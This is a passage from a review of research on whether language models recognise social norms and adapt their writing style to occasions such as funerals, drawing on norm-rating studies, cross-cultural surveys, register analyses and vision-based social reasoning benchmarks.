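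Models may be especially suited to this task because their training text comes from so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) reports the view that a model is a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". The comparison of models with individuals is the weakest part of the study, but the R² values don't depend on it.

Knowing the average is also useful in practice. A eulogy has to suit a whole congregation, so a writer who can predict the typical mourner's reaction will avoid most mistakes. But the average doesn't show how much people disagree. A joke that everyone finds mildly out of place may get the same average rating as one that delights half the mourners and appals the rest, though the second could do much more harm.

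A second objection is that the prompt names the situation, so a high score is no evidence that the model could recognise a funeral from "the service is at eleven". A test that showed a picture of the scene would at least require the model to recognise the situation.

### Norms that one detail cancels

The combinations in these studies are also very bare. "Reading in church" leaves open whether the person is holding a hymn book or a phone, and most people would want to know before judging. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, built a collection of 155,000 norms around such details. They described each situation with a scheme called SCENE, based on an earlier book by Goffman that compares social life to theatre. It has five parts:

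| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The kind of place | A café |
| Environment | Conditions such as the time, the noise or the country | A quiet morning |
| Roles | The part each person plays | Customer or barista |
| Attributes | Characteristics such as age, religion or health | Adult |
| Behaviours | What people are doing | Drinking hot coffee |

A customer drinking coffee in a café is behaving normally, but a barista who does the same at work breaks a norm. Learning that the person is a barista at work can therefore overturn a judgement that was reasonable before. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

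The details also have to be judged together. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is usually fine to drink a soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink a soda, but not for a waiter to drink one while working. This is an interaction in Price and Bouffard's sense, with one more variable. In a eulogy, even more details can interact. A story about the uncle's drinking is risky at most funerals, welcome if the mourners are gathering in his favourite pub, and terrible if he died from drinking.

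The researchers collected such cases by giving annotators a setting and a behaviour and asking what would make the behaviour expected, acceptable or unexpected. For instance, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, and from a patient who is still checking in. The annotators used an average of 2.6 details for each norm. Because the behaviour and setting stay the same while the details change, the collection provides plenty of material for contrast pairs.

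Models of the time could learn some of this. After training on part of the collection, the best of three small classifiers chose the correct label out of three 75% of the time for combinations of setting and behaviour that were not in its training data. These classifiers are far weaker than current models. The human-written entries are also an unreliable standard, because when other people checked a sample, the majority judged only 55% of the situations to be correctly labelled.

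Ziems and colleagues' collection shows that the American rating study leaves untested how well models judge what is appropriate in unusual circumstances. A model could estimate all 555 averages perfectly using only default norms, the ones that hold when nothing unusual is going on. People often mention a detail in a request because it makes their situation unusual.

### Learning one group's norms

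General knowledge is not enough when a norm belongs to a single group. In a chat among some college friends, for example, a joke may be the accepted response to bad news, and sincere sympathy would seem odd. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models can pick up such norms as they go along. It is unrelated to Ziems and colleagues' scheme of the same name.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) places the tested model in a group chat with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. These members follow a norm that the model is never told, such as using titles instead of first names or replying with an emoji instead of a written message. At each turn the model can write a message, react with an emoji or stay silent. If it breaks the norm, the others show disapproval in one of six ways, such as ignoring the message, rebuking the model directly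 or mockingly imitating it. The paper calls expectations about such reactions metanorms, and argues that social intelligence depends on them as well as on the norms themselves.

The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, one group answers bad exam results with dark humour, while another expects sympathy. A model that is always kind will fit in with the second group by luck and fail with the first. Each model took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

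| Model | Backed down after disapproval | Correlation between examples seen and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The first column shows how often a model apologised, retracted or changed its style within three turns of a disapproving reaction. Across the models, this happened most often after direct rebukes (80%) and least often after mocking imitation (61%). This fits the older finding that models have trouble with irony, though here the irony was aimed at the model.

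The second column shows how learning by example was measured. For chats in which the model broke the norm at least once, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how many times it had seen others follow the norm before its first breach, then correlated that count with the share of its later actions that were also breaches. A negative correlation means that the model broke the norm less after seeing more examples. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a clear negative correlation.

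The negative correlation is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A model whose habits happen to suit the group will tend to make its first mistake late, after many examples, and make few mistakes after that. This produces a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing. Half of the scenario types include a planted breach and its punishment before the model first acts. Comparing these with the other half would be a cleaner test, but the reported correlations combine the two.

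In the opposing pairs, which give the clearest result, compliance across the models was 99% when the group used informal address but 64% when it used titles. The models also did better when the group wanted full answers (91%) than when it wanted short ones (82%). Much of the models' apparent fitting in was therefore their usual chatty helpfulness, which happened to match the group.

The study has other weaknesses. Gemini 3 Flash played the other members and also judged the results, which may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro. The disapproval took its intended form in only 72% of the chats with a breach. The paper is also visibly unfinished, and reports 21,952 valid combinations of ingredients when at most 15,288 are possible. The gap between the two newest models and the rest is probably real, since it appears in both measures, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

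### Whose norms are the standard?

So far, "appropriate" has mostly meant what Americans consider appropriate. The 555 raters lived in the United States, as did Ziems and colleagues' annotators. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) generated conversations that follow English, Chinese and Korean norms, but they note that their "English" norms are those of the United States and may not hold in Britain or Australia.

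A much wider standard now comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings.

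Within a typical society, the models still distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They did much worse at distinguishing between societies. For each combination, Eriksson and colleagues compared the spread of the societies' ratings with the spread of the models' estimates. They also checked whether the models correctly identified which societies were stricter.

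| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the real variation | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The two results are compatible because societies agree about most things. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' account of the survey, explains that people everywhere care about not harming others and about dignity in formal situations. A model that gave every society the same ratings would therefore do well within each one but miss the differences between them.

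The models understated the differences between countries, but within each society they exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour, spreading their ratings 33% to 58% more widely than people did. Their knowledge of national differences was also uneven. GPT-5's correlation with the real pattern averaged 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. This may be because people write a lot about where kissing in public causes offence and very little about where talking does.

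Naming the country only partly solves the problem. Asking in the local language helped a little more, but for two of the four models the extra variation did not match the real differences any better. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no country, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings matched the models' estimates for the United States better than they matched the actual American survey ratings, and between 3 and 23 other societies had survey ratings closer to the defaults. A user who asks about a funeral without saying where it is will probably get advice based on a somewhat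 inaccurate idea of American norms.

The survey is an imperfect standard too. Its samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of the respondents in each society were students, whose views of proper behaviour at a funeral may not be the ones that matter most to a grieving family. The high share of students probably doesn't explain the poor results, though, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked specifically about students.

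Any national average also hides disagreement within the country. In the American study, men and women, liberals and conservatives, and older and younger people gave almost the same ratings, with correlations of 0.97 or more. But those correlations are based on each behaviour's average rating across all 15 situations, so they can miss disagreement about particular situations. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found only small effects of age and gender, though people agreed with one another less in same-country contexts than in those involving other countries.

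Norms also change. Americans in 2023 rated fighting and arguing as considerably less appropriate than Price and Bouffard's students had. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models could identify such changes by asking them to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, across 26 societies. Always guessing that norms had relaxed would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Three of the four models did worse than that, at about half, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time.

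A speech or a card is usually best judged by the norms of the people who will receive it. A national average is a fallback for when the model knows nothing more about them. Settling norms by a majority vote among annotators is therefore risky. In Ziems and colleagues' collection, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. If most annotators had been equally unfamiliar with it, a model that gave the correct answer would have lost a point.

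## Do models change their language to fit the situation?

A model may recognise that a eulogy should be warm and personal and still write one in the style of an annual report. This failure of adjustment is fairly easy to detect in language because much of a register lies in its grammar, and linguists had a method for counting grammatical features by computer decades before chatbots existed.

### Counting grammar

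In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), Biber counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as contractions and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. He then looked for features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for example, tend to use "I" and "you" a lot and contain relatively few nouns. He found six such patterns, which he called dimensions.

To score a new text, a researcher first counts each feature and converts the count to a rate per 1,000 words. They then standardise the rate by subtracting the feature's average in a reference collection and dividing by its standard deviation. If contractions average 15 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 20 (invented figures), a text with 40 per 1,000 gets (40 − 15)/20 = 1.25. Without this step, nouns would outweigh rarer features just because they are much more common. Finally, the researcher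 multiplies each standardised rate by the feature's weight on a dimension and adds up the results. On the first dimension, contractions have a weight of 0.90 and nouns −0.80.

| | One end | Other end | Typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | "I" and "you", contractions, verbs such as "think" |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses, few words like "here" or "yesterday" |
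| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | "Must", "will", verbs such as "urge" |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Carefully integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" |

The first dimension is the most useful for occasions like funerals. Here are two invented texts about the same death, each thirty words long. One is a condolence note to the widow:

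> I can't believe he's gone. I keep thinking you'll both come up the path, late again, and I don't really know what to say. I'm here if you need me.

The other is a notice in the local paper:

> Raymond Ellis, a retired bus driver and keen pigeon breeder, died at the county hospital on Tuesday after a short illness. The funeral service will be held at Hillside Chapel on Friday.

| | Condolence note | Notice of death |
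|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 5 | 0 |
| "I", "me" and "you" | 7 | 0 |
| Verbs of thought | 3 | 0 |
| Nouns | 1 | 16 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 6 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 3 |

The first three features make a text more involved and the last three make it more informational, so the texts fall at opposite ends of the dimension. The notice would hurt the widow if she received it instead of the note, and the note wouldn't tell newspaper readers when the funeral is.

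Thirty words are far too few for a reliable score. The score also doesn't measure tact, since a tactless line like "At least you won't have to wait for him any more" is just as involved as the note.

### Writing from a description

Most studies of register in language models give the model the start of a human text and ask it to continue. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) call this explicit register conditioning and object that the model only has to copy patterns already in the text. In implicit register conditioning, the prompt describes the situation, and the model has to work out what kind of language fits.

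"Implicit" here refers to the language, as the prompts mostly state the situation. One prompt has the model write for a British newspaper and includes a one-sentence summary of the story. Another requests a conversation and lists the speakers' ages, jobs and relationship, where they are and what they talk about. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether models adjust their language to a situation, rather than whether they recognise it.

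Nieth and colleagues tested seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, on five registers. For each register they compared 600 human texts with 600 from each model, all about 400 words long. The human texts predate the release of ChatGPT.

To compare the two sets, they used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Each text becomes a point with 67 coordinates, one for each of Biber's features. A function *k* gives the similarity of two texts, which is 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

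k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is then:

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

If the model's texts resemble human texts as much as human texts resemble one another, and vary as much, the terms cancel and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.40 among the human texts, 0.50 among the model's and 0.35 between the two sets, the result is 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.20. A model that wrote every text in the same perfectly average style would also get a poor score, because its texts would be too similar to one another, which comparing averages alone would not detect.

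Two random samples of human texts also differ slightly. Nieth and colleagues estimated how much by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the same collection, and the squared discrepancy rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Every model's squared discrepancy was above this value in every register.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell human from model texts by the 67 features alone. Guessing would be right half the time.

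| Register | Human texts | Closest to people | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recordings of everyday British talk | Qwen 3 | 98.8% |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 | 95.4% |
| Academic prose | Introductions to language-technology papers | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
| Stories | Posts on a Reddit writing forum | Qwen 3 | 92.3% |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |

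Conversation was the hardest register, and all seven models made it less involved than real talk. Larger models were not consistently closer to human language. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, although it greatly improved the stories and news written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Rewording the conversation prompt changed how far the models were from human conversation but not their ranking.

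In every register, the models used longer words than people did. They also nearly always used more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "attendance". When asked for a story about how a Jeep got into a rooftop office, a Reddit user began with some leftover pizza in the fridge. Gemma 3 12B began with a "cavernous space" and "surprisingly resilient foliage", and put ten adjectives before nouns, compared with the Reddit user's two.

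The finding that no model fell within the human range is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. With 600 texts, even a slight but consistent difference puts a model outside that range. The human samples also came from the same source, so reporters at a British newspaper might well fall outside the range of BBC articles too. The conversation test compares real speech with conversations that models were asked to write, and a playwright would also leave out most of the false starts.

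The distance from human writing also doesn't show how much a model changes its style between situations. A model could change its style almost as much as people do between news and conversation, and still fall outside the human range in both. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, measured the change more directly by comparing college essays with encyclopedia entries. People's essays and entries differed clearly on the study's main dimension of style, which was based on common words like "the" and "not". ChatGPT-3.5's essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other with one prompt, and differed less than people's with another. The model dates from 2022, so the study is mainly useful as an example of the right comparison to make.

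### Continuing and editing people's texts

If models only had trouble working out the register from a description, they should do well when shown a sample of it. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models about 500 words from each of several thousand texts and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The texts ranged from academic articles to podcasts and film scripts.

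GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Smiling at the mourners, he began", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations at 2.1 times. It also used "tapestry" about 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The word is fine in a novel but strange in a podcast. GPT-4o used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, which would be a disadvantage when writing a comic roast.

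In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) used 600 of these texts to test whether GPT-4o could tell a person's continuation from its own. It was right 96% of the time for fiction but only 33% for podcasts, which is worse than guessing. Simply comparing the style of each continuation with the opening passage gave the right answer for every podcast. GPT-4o may therefore misjudge what speech looks like, in addition to any difficulty in producing it.

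Reinhart and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in answering requests. The base versions of Llama 3 used most features about as often as humans do, but the instruction-tuned versions didn't.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found much the same with a wider set of 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They measured how much each continuation differed from the human one on Biber's dimensions, compared with how much two halves of a human text normally differ. Most models shifted towards the informational end of the first dimension and towards explicit reference on the third. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts, differing from them about as much as their two halves differ from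 each other.

A language model can therefore match human registers closely, at least when continuing a text. But Nieth and colleagues left out base models because they can't reliably follow a request. Someone who wants a eulogy has to use an instruction-tuned model and accept the drift that comes with it.

The drift also depends on the type of text. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with its completion version, which only continues text. The two differed mainly in fiction, while their press and academic texts were about the same. The assistant's usual style suits a report, so the drift does little harm there.

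Two further results limit what such experiments can show about everyday use. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long hidden instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short instruction. A study that sends requests without such instructions may therefore measure a different style from the one users get. The models also drifted much further in Czech than in English. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as bad as the worst English ones.

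When a user asks for edits, the draft shows which register they want. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's revision. They gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
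|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

The expert feedback sometimes called for real changes, so the models were not simply ignoring the request for minimal edits. But the students had the same feedback and barely changed their grammar. Losing half the pronouns makes an opinion piece stiffer. In a eulogy, "I", "we" and "he" carry much of what makes the speech personal, so a niece who asks a chatbot only to fix her commas could get back a generic speech.

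### Implied and named social groups

Language also varies with who is speaking. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities they associated with lower or higher social class. They identified the communities by topic, such as frugality and benefits for the lower group and golf and sailing for the higher one. They asked four models, including GPT-5, to complete each text from its first 25 words, then compared the completions with the originals on 94 features.

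The study used three prompts. One asked for a completion, another asked the model to keep the same style, and the last also named the writer's social class. The first two gave almost the same results, with the models adapting only slightly to the writer's class. When the prompt named the class, the models adapted more but often overdid it. For example, they used words of similar length for both groups without the label, but with it they used shorter words than the lower group did and longer words than the higher group did. Mistral and Qwen also wrote longer texts for the higher group, although that group's own posts tended to be shorter.

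The models' weak response to the unlabelled texts may be reasonable, because the two groups' Reddit posts are very similar. Their average reading levels, in American school grades, are 7.04 and 7.18. Twenty-five words are poor evidence of such a small difference, and a careful writer wouldn't change much either. But giving one of the models up to 80 words had little effect, so lack of evidence is probably not the whole explanation.

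The exaggeration is harder to justify, since the label gave the models no reason to go beyond what real writers do. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) points to something similar. It reports that a model's writing became informal, simple and self-referencing when the model was told to sound especially human, while people given the same instruction hardly changed their writing.

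If models treat occasions as they treat social classes, stating the occasion can make their writing more stereotyped. A user who writes "for a funeral" avoids a birthday toast but may get a stock funeral speech with no personal details about the person who died. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested funerals.

### From the wording back to the speaker

Listeners also judge speakers by their wording. Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge speakers as people do. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and an insurance agent asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, a friend who is vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle asks the same question.

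In an earlier experiment, 371 people rated speakers in six such scenarios on competence, likeability and other traits. They generally found precise speakers more competent, especially when the situation called for precision. For example, "about $500" makes a worse impression on an insurer than on a friend. The experiment produced ten clear effects of this kind.

GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction of all ten effects right. To see whether they also got the strength right, Mühlenbernd divided the size of each effect in the model's ratings by its size in people's ratings. For example, if precision raises people's ratings of competence by 1 point and the model's by 2.5, the ratio is 2.5. The table shows how far these ratios were from 1 on average, so 0 would be a perfect match.

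| The prompt asks the model to consider | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Other ways to say it | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| What the speaker knows and wants | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini overreacted to a single "about", often by two or three times the human effect. Thinking about alternative wordings made the overreaction worse, although Park and colleagues had found that training on alternatives helped a model understand indirect answers. Claude and Gemini reacted more moderately when they considered several reasons why the speaker might have said "about". The overreaction fits the errors on the "Have you done your homework?" questions, where models also gave one cue too much weight.

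The exact figures should be read with some caution. In the paper's sample of the basic prompt for competence, the question is how "confident" Jamie sounds, while in the prompt about knowledge and motives it is how "competent" Jamie sounds. If this isn't a misprint, part of the improvement comes from asking a different question.

In practice, a chatbot risks reading too much into how a user writes. Someone who types "need smth short for grandad" may be grieving, busy or on a bus. A model that infers from the spelling that the writer is careless and the occasion is casual would repeat Gemini's mistake.

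### Messages of sympathy

Supportive replies to people in difficulty are the closest thing to condolences in this research. An important difference is that the chatbot usually writes these replies as itself, but writes a condolence note in someone else's name.

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had people rate replies to posts about everyday troubles such as work and parenting. The raters found the models' replies empathic, though each model had a distinct and predictable style of punctuation, emojis and word choice.

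*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes the sameness in more detail by labelling what each part of a reply does. One common template begins with an optional expression of feeling, then alternates between restating the person's situation and telling them that their feelings make sense. An invented example is "I'm so sorry. You've lost the person you talked to every day, and of course the house feels empty." In one set of replies, 88% to 92% of the models' replies contained this pattern, compared with 61% of people's. In another set, the figures were 62% to 88% for models and 12% for people.

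Using a template in a condolence note isn't a serious problem, because people rely on set phrases there too. But readers in such a study rate each reply separately, so their ratings can't show the effect of repetition. A bereaved family might read forty cards in a week. If ten of them restate the loss and then validate the grief, the family may notice, and the tenth card will comfort them less than the first.

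Eulogies are even harder for models, because a good one depends on details that no template contains. Models' tendency to use more nouns and fewer pronouns would also harm a eulogy more than most texts. But this is an inference from essays and fiction, and a test on real eulogies could prove it wrong.

### Does an assistant have to write like people?

One could object that most of these studies measure how closely a text resembles human writing, when users want a good text. Human texts are often bad, so a clear how-to article may be an improvement on a rambling forum post even if it falls outside the human range. Nieth and colleagues note that the texts closest to human writing are not guaranteed to be fluent, correct or convincing.

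A separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues supports this objection. In it, 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who let the model write much of the text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model.

The objection is strongest when the assistant speaks for itself and much weaker when the text will go out under someone's name. A chatbot answering a question about probate law has no human participant to imitate, and a slightly dense style is at worst a nuisance. But mourners at a funeral expect the niece's speech to sound like her, and it fails if it doesn't, however polished it is. The writers' satisfaction is also weak evidence here, because the researchers didn't ask the audience.

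Distance from the human average is a crude standard, even for texts a model writes in someone else's name, because it includes differences that don't matter to readers. In a text for a funeral, a few extra participial clauses count towards the distance just as a missing "I" does, though only the missing "I" might bother anyone. It would be more informative to check whether a model's condolence notes differ from its death notices in the same direction as people's do, and by a similar amount.

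### Newer models

Nieth and colleagues tested only open models, and none of the larger studies of register included the strongest models of late 2026. The size of the gaps they found is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The direction of the drift is more likely to hold for current systems, because it appears in models from several companies and of very different sizes. GPT-5-mini changed the grammar of the student essays more than the other two models did, and in Milička and colleagues' comparison, newer models did not reliably write more like people.

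More recent work gives no sign that the problem has disappeared. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes a 2026 study by Clark, Martin and Mahowald in which most models used denser grammar than people in conversation. Another study on the list found that GPT-5's academic prose was emotionally flat, while GPT-4o's had expressed more approval and admiration than people's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that six models asked to imitate individual reviewers still had recognisable styles of their own.

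*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer models write news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones. But only the newer models in the study are instruction-tuned, so the difference may be due more to tuning than to the models' age.

Base models largely avoid the drift, so it is not a fixed limit of the technology. Reinhart's list also describes an experiment in which further training on real tweets greatly reduced the difference between models' tweets and people's. A current model given several of the niece's own letters might well do better than these studies suggest, though examples helped only a little in Nieth and colleagues' experiment.

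In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers either named the kind of text they wanted or supplied the beginning of it, so the results provide little evidence about whether models can recognise the social situation themselves.

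## Can models tell what kind of occasion a picture shows?

A photograph can supply some of the social cues missing from a typed request. A user who types "something short about Grandad" gives little sign of the mood, but a picture of the family may show dark coats, flowers and people standing close together without talking. A vision-language model that understood these cues could often infer the occasion before the user named it.

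### Family pictures, school portraits and funerals

People recognise kinds of photograph largely by pose, dress and setting. In a school portrait, a child in uniform sits at a slight angle in front of a plain backdrop and smiles at the photographer's request. The picture shows almost nothing of the school, and several hundred other children have a nearly identical one from the same morning. In family snapshots, which are less formal, people squeeze together and look at whoever is holding the camera, someone is partly out of frame, and a cake or a Christmas tree shows the occasion. Few people pose at funerals, so the pictures tend to show flowers, the coffin and the backs of the mourners.

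None of these cues is reliable alone. Dark suits and flowers are also common at weddings, and mourners in parts of Asia wear white. Cousins who meet only at funerals often smile for a group photograph at the meal afterwards. A model that gives too much weight to the smiles will suggest a caption for a family reunion.

The intended audience matters too. In *Gender Advertisements* (1979), a study of how advertisers pose men and women, Goffman distinguished private pictures from public ones. People make private pictures for those close to the subjects, mostly to commemorate occasions, relationships and achievements. Public pictures, such as advertisements and news photographs, are for a wide audience of strangers.

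A picture doesn't always show whether it is private or public. A school portrait is private on a grandmother's mantelpiece and public in a newspaper report about a missing child. An insurance company can use unrelated actors to imitate a family snapshot, even cropping out an elbow. If viewers know it is an advertisement, the picture is what Goffman calls a keying of a family snapshot.

To test directly whether models recognise occasions, researchers could show them photographs like these and ask what is going on, who took the picture and for whom. The main tests of social understanding in pictures usually consist of questions about whether a behaviour is acceptable or what someone should do next. These tests are still useful, because a model that misidentifies the occasion will often answer such questions incorrectly.

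### What to do next

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on short first-person videos of everyday activities, each ending just before the person wearing the camera has to act. In one, somebody's boot is stuck in the mud. The wearer could step in and pull, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, find another route, or move to dry ground and let the person use them as an anchor. The last is the right answer because it helps without getting two people stuck. The model has to choose the best action and the best reason for it, and mark which actions would be sensible.

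The test in *EgoNormia* has 1,853 questions. People scored 92.4%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%. It scored 64.7% on a subset of 200 questions whose answers five people had agreed on. An earlier version of the paper reported a best score of 45% on the full test.

There are few more recent scores. *ACT2SEE* (2026), which trains a model to fetch or generate extra video frames while it reasons, reports results for the 200-question subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro still leads with 64.7%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scores 48.9% before this training and 51.3% after it, both above GPT-4o's 45.5%. The comparison leaves out the leading models of 2026, which would probably score higher than any of these.

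A higher score would not necessarily mean better judgement. For *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed the official answers and often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers were wrong about what was happening or what was most urgent. In a video of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer is to rake up the clippings, but the annotators would finish mowing the strip first. The human score can still be 92.4% because people can agree on the best of five options without thinking that any of them is good.

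Li and colleagues had models propose their own actions and support them with visible facts and reasons. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the annotators'. GPT-5.2 did best of the twelve models, but scored only 0.385. People also scored low when tested on actions alone. Three people who each suggested one action per video for 30 of the videos averaged 0.257 for how closely their action matched an annotated one. On the same measure, the twelve models' averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 across the full set of 190 videos.

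The comparison shows that a low score can simply mean that several actions were reasonable. It doesn't prove that models judge manners better than people do, because the two worked under different conditions. People also disagreed about what kind of occasion they were seeing. In a climbing video, the three participants took a huddle for a group ritual or a game, while the annotators saw a crowd that the camera wearer had to get past.

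Even a model that recognises the occasion may mistake the user's part in it. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models a baseball game from behind home plate and asked what they could appropriately do next from that position. The right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch, as the umpire would. Qwen3.5 instead chose to hold the bat ready, as the batter in the picture is doing.

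GPT-5.4, the best model, got 66.1% of the 1,000 questions right. One person who answered 200 of them got 94.5% right. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or listen, but 50.9% when it was to do something. Models often chose the action that another person in the picture was already doing. When Jung and colleagues added an option of this kind to a sample of Rezaei and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by nearly half.

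A chatbot with this weakness might respond to a photograph of a burial by offering condolences as if the user were the widow standing at the grave, when the user may be the neighbour who took the photograph.

### Pictures that differ in one detail

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,272 pairs of contrasting pictures from 16 countries. In one Japanese pair, a guest at a celebration gives a plate decorated with koi. A plate with four koi is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three has no special meaning. The model receives one picture at a time, with the country's name, and classifies the behaviour as culturally significant, offensive or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

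The researchers took the norms from three existing text collections and had GPT-4o describe scenes that would illustrate them. Image generators then produced most of the pictures. In 28% of the pairs, a generator edited one picture to make the other, for example by turning a red envelope yellow. Only 7% of the pairs are photographs from the web. The researchers recruited 212 people from the countries concerned to check 8,456 candidate pairs, and kept fewer than 40% of them.

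Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 21 models tested, getting 25.3% of pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a much smaller open model, got 23.0%, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%.

These scores are poor even compared with guessing. In 63.7% of the pairs, one picture is culturally significant and the other is neutral. Choosing between those two labels at random for each picture would get a quarter of these pairs right, or about 16% of the whole test. GPT-4o scored 16.3%. A model can score below chance by giving both pictures in a pair the same label, which is always wrong. The small model PaliGemma 2 3B apparently called every picture significant and scored zero.

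Gemini failed three pairs out of four, but this doesn't measure how often it would offend people. Some pairs combine a significant picture with a neutral one, and neither shows anything offensive. A model that doesn't recognise why a red envelope matters more than a yellow one lacks some cultural knowledge, but it may do no harm. The labels are also debatable, since only two of the three annotators had to agree on each.

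How well models detect offensive behaviour matters more in practice. Yerukola and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses offensive pictures or flags harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 and GPT-5.2 only 17.9, although they got similar shares of the pairs right. Gemini would therefore be much better at telling a user whether a photograph will upset the host.

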